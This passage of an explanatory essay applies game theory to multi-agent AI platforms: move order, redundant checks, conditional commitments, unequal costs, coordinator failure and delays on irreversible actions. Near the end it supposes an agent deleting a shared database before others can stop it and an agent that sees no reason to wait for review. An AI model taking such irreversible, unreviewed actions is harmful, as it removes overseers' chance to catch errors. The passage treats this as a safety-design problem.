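*Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* (Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues, 2009) tested this model with pairs of people. In one version of the game, total contributions were lower in sequential than in simultaneous play, as predicted. But first movers did not get the predicted advantage. Some second movers punished a low first contribution by giving less than would have been best for themselves, and first movers gave more as a result. An agent that only maximises its own payoff would not punish like this, so groups of such agents may do worse than these people did.

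The order of moves also affects which agents are left spare. Suppose eight of ten agents must run a check and they decide in turn. If errors are rare and checking is burdensome enough, the first two agents skip it, and the platform fails if any of the other eight makes an error. With an error rate of 1% per agent, that happens 7.7% of the time. An operator can instead require the first eight to check and keep the last two in reserve. If one check is missing, the ninth agent might leave it to the tenth, but the tenth has a reason to run it because the outcome then depends on that agent alone. Even if the ninth always leaves a single missing check to the tenth, the platform fails only about 0.09% of the time. The reserve agents rarely have to work, and they have an incentive to do so when needed, which spare agents in a simultaneous game usually lack.

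### Taking turns over many rounds

Alternating moves can also help a group leave a bad equilibrium. Suppose two agents use the same file format. The old format is worth 1 per turn to each, a new one would be worth 2 to each, and mismatched formats are worth nothing. If both choose simultaneously in every round, each may keep the old format forever because it expects the other to do so. If they take turns, agent A can switch and give up 1 for a single turn. Agent B then does best to follow, because it knows A will still be using the new format during B's next turn.

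Lagunoff and Matsui (1996), in *Asynchronous Choice in Repeated Coordination Games*, prove a general version of this argument. If players move at different times, have the same interests and are patient enough, the only equilibrium payoff is the one that is best for everyone. This holds for any finite number of players, though larger groups need more patience. If ten agents move in turn and all must match to benefit, they go without the benefit for nine turns during a switch, compared with one turn for a pair.

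The weakest-link game and the stag hunt do not quite fit these assumptions. Players agree on the best outcome, but a player that raises its effort alone does worse than the others. For two patient players in such games, *On Asynchronicity of Moves and Coordination* (2015) shows that play is sure to end in the payoff-dominant equilibrium only if that equilibrium is also risk-dominant. The proof covers equilibria in which players respond only to the current situation. In the stag hunt from *Rationality Check!*, hunting hare is risk-dominant, so taking turns would not guarantee that the hunters end up hunting stag.

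A period of preparation can remove this obstacle. Calcagno, Lovo and colleagues (2018) analyse games in which players choose provisional actions, revise them at different times, and receive payoffs only from the actions in place at a deadline. If two players agree on which outcome is best, that outcome is the only equilibrium. A player that moves to high effort early loses nothing while it waits for the other. Agents on a shared platform could publish their planned checks and revise them in turn before any plan takes effect. The two-player result is a reason to try coordinating before actions have consequences, though it does not show that this would work for ten agents.

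Calcagno and colleagues find that when two players prefer different equilibria, the outcome depends on the payoffs and on how often each player can revise its action. So if each of two agents wants the other to adopt its format, which one can revise more often can determine the format they use, even though neither format is better for the pair.

### Committing to match the others

Moving in turn still leaves the first agent exposed. A *conditional commitment*, such as "I will do as much as the others do", can protect every agent. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2026) studies games in which each player commits to a *reaction function*, a rule that determines its action from the actions of the others. The players might use smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain (a shared digital record) that nobody can change once they are in place.

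A *fixed point* is an outcome consistent with every player's rule, and only fixed points can occur. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose both players commit to cooperate if and only if the other does. Joint cooperation and joint defection are both fixed points. A player that switches to unconditional defection leaves joint defection as the only fixed point, so it gains nothing.

In the weakest-link game, the natural conditional rule is to match the lowest effort among the others. Suppose ten agents each receive twice the lowest effort minus their own. If one agent commits to an effort of 4 and the rest match it, everyone receives 4. Without the rule, the other nine might have chosen 10 and received −2 each. The rule solves the trust problem because an agent can offer to go as high as 10 without risking a loss if others choose less.

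Gudmundsson and Hougaard argue for matching the lowest effort on the basis of two conditions. First, when a player faces a group whose members all follow one rule, it should do at least as well with its own rule as it would by adopting theirs. Second, the player should respond identically to situations that offer it the same payoffs. Among rules under which a player never invests less when others invest more, only matching the lowest effort meets both conditions.

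Matching isn't always the best response. Suppose an agent has one partner, which always stays one unit below it. If the agent matches the partner, the only consistent outcome is zero effort from both. If it commits to 10, the partner chooses 9 and the agent receives 2 × 9 − 10 = 8. Gudmundsson and Hougaard prove that matching is at least as good as any alternative against all rules under which effort never falls as others' effort rises, but only when the gain from coordination is small. With effort levels from 0 to 10, each unit of the lowest effort must be worth less than 1.11 times the cost of a unit of effort. In the 1990 laboratory experiment, it was worth twice the cost.

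The agents' rules may also fail to determine a single outcome. If all ten agents match the lowest effort, each of the eleven common effort levels, including zero, is consistent with their rules. Gudmundsson and Hougaard assume that players judge a set of rules by the consistent outcome they like best. In practice, the contract would need an instruction to choose the highest level, which it could do by starting with everyone at 10 and applying the rules repeatedly until nothing changes. With four or more players, some set of rules can support any outcome as an equilibrium, so the power to commit does not by itself lead to a good one. The theory also assumes that the players know one another's payoffs.

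Whether promises need enforcement depends on the game. In the weakest-link game, an agent gains nothing by breaking its promise, because its low effort lowers its own payoff. Where benefits add up, an agent can gain by breaking its promise, so the promise needs enforcement. Gudmundsson and Hougaard propose that each player deposit the most it might have to invest. The contract then collects the players' rules, finds a fixed point, makes the investments and returns the unused money.

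For games where benefits add up, one recommended strategy is to match the others' average contribution, rounded down. If one of ten agents contributes nothing and the other nine start at 10, each of the nine sees an average of 8.9 and drops to 8. They then drop to 7 and continue down to zero, so the free rider loses everyone's support. If the agents rounded up instead, one could contribute 9 while the rest stayed at 10, because the others would see an average of 9.9.

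Conditional commitments work well for money, which a contract can hold and transfer. But something outside the contract has to measure how thoroughly an agent has checked an update. An agent may also promise an effort of 10, intend to deliver it, and make a mistake after the other nine agents have done their part. Like moving in turn, a commitment removes doubt about what agents will choose but doesn't prevent errors in carrying out those choices. It is also unclear how well language models would use conditional rules, since the contracts that barely helped in *GT-HARMBENCH* bound only the other side.

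### When effort costs more for some agents

In a weakest-link game with unequal costs, every common effort level remains an equilibrium as long as each agent gains more from a one-unit rise in the lowest effort than a unit of its own effort costs. If this fails for even one agent, the only equilibrium is zero effort. Suppose there are ten agents, and each gains 2 when the lowest effort rises by one unit. A unit of effort costs nine of them 1 and the tenth 2.5. The tenth agent saves 2.5 and loses only 2 for each unit it cuts, so it cuts its effort to zero and the others follow.

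A small payment to the tenth agent can fix this. The other nine each gain 1 for every unit the whole group adds. If each pays the tenth 0.06 per unit, the tenth receives 0.54 and prefers high effort. A subsidy spread evenly among all ten would waste most of the money, because the joint outcome depends on the agent with the worst ratio of cost to value.

The agent with the highest ratio b/a needs the most confidence in the others. Suppose the ratio is 0.1 for nine agents and 0.9 for the tenth. If they move in sequence, the tenth should move last, so that it doesn't have to rely on anyone's future move. The group then reaches high effort only when the error rate is below about 23%, compared with 1.2% if the tenth agent moves first.

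In a best-shot game, an agent that differs from the others should also move last, but there it should be the one that can do the job with the least effort, because the last agent ends up doing it. If it moves earlier, it can leave the work to an agent that needs more effort. One volunteer is still enough, as in the symmetric case, but now it matters which agent volunteers.

### An agent that cannot do better

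An agent may be willing to contribute more but unable to. If one of ten agents cannot exceed an effort of 6, the equilibria above 6 disappear and the lower ones remain. Promises, penalties and bonuses cannot raise this limit, so the operator has to improve the agent, replace it or have another agent repeat its work. In a threshold game where contributions add up, the others could make up the shortfall, as Claude's copies did for one Qwen copy.

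An agent's limit does more damage when the others don't know about it. With the payoffs used above, ten agents at full effort receive 10 each. If the nine stronger agents know about the limit and match it, each receives 6. If they don't know and choose 10, each receives 2. An agent whose ability is in doubt should therefore move first, so that the others see its limit before they commit any effort. An agent that is able but reluctant, because it finds effort burdensome, is best placed last.

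The possibility that one agent is limited can sometimes help a group coordinate. Rasmusen (2017) shows in *Incomplete Information in Repeated Coordination Games* that if there is a small chance that one player can make only a single move, that player can act as though this is true, and the others will coordinate with it. For example, an agent that might be built to run every check thoroughly gives its partner a reason to do the same. However, Rasmusen finds that this possibility reduces efficiency in a repeated game where the players prefer different equilibria.

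One dependable agent helps a large weakest-link group much less than it helps a pair. In a group of ten with b/a = 1/2, it lowers the confidence the others need in each of their eight remaining partners from 0.926 to 0.917.

### A coordinator the group cannot spare

Counting deviations is enough only if it doesn't matter which agents deviate. Suppose a platform has one coordinator and nine workers, and needs the coordinator and at least seven workers to run. It can run with two failed workers, but it stops if the coordinator fails. If each agent fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, the platform fails 1.01% of the time. A platform that needs any eight of ten equal agents fails only 0.011% of the time, even though both platforms need at least eight working agents.

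Almost all the additional risk comes from the coordinator. Making every worker perfect would reduce the failure rate only from 1.01% to 1%, while adding a second coordinator that can take over would reduce it to about 0.02%. The rule for counting spare systems still works within each role, but spare workers can't replace a missing coordinator. The position effects in Huang and colleagues' software teams suggest that spares should also be counted separately for each role when agents pass on faulty work instead of stopping.

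A backup coordinator also creates a best-shot game, so the operator should assign the job to one coordinator and have the other watch for visible signs of failure, as the reserves do in the threshold example. The backup needs a clear signal to take over, and it may not get one if the main coordinator keeps sending confident but wrong instructions.

### Fast and irreversible actions

Spare systems help only if they can respond in time. Suppose one agent is about to delete a shared database and any of the other nine can stop it. Each notices at a random moment, after ten minutes on average and independently of the others. If the deletion takes 40 seconds, the chance that at least one notices in time is 1 − e^(−0.6), or 45%. If a delay gives them ten minutes, the chance rises to 99.99%. To get the same protection within 40 seconds, the operator would need 135 observers.

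Copies that all miss the same danger would add even less, and a longer delay would not help if none of them detected it. A head start also works much like the attacker's advantage in the essay on redundant alignment, because defenders that are strong enough together may still act too late.

Speed weakens the remedies for the unilateralist's curse but does not change its main result. A majority vote cannot prevent an action completed before the vote, and a fast agent acts before it can learn that the others have decided against acting.

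In a weakest-link game, by contrast, a fast agent does little harm if its choice is visible, because the others can match high effort with more confidence and avoid wasting their own when its effort is low. Speed is dangerous when the agent can take an action that the others cannot undo. An operator can let a fast agent prepare such an action immediately but delay its execution until the others have had time to check it. The platform has to enforce the delay, because an agent that has misjudged the action may also see no reason to wait.
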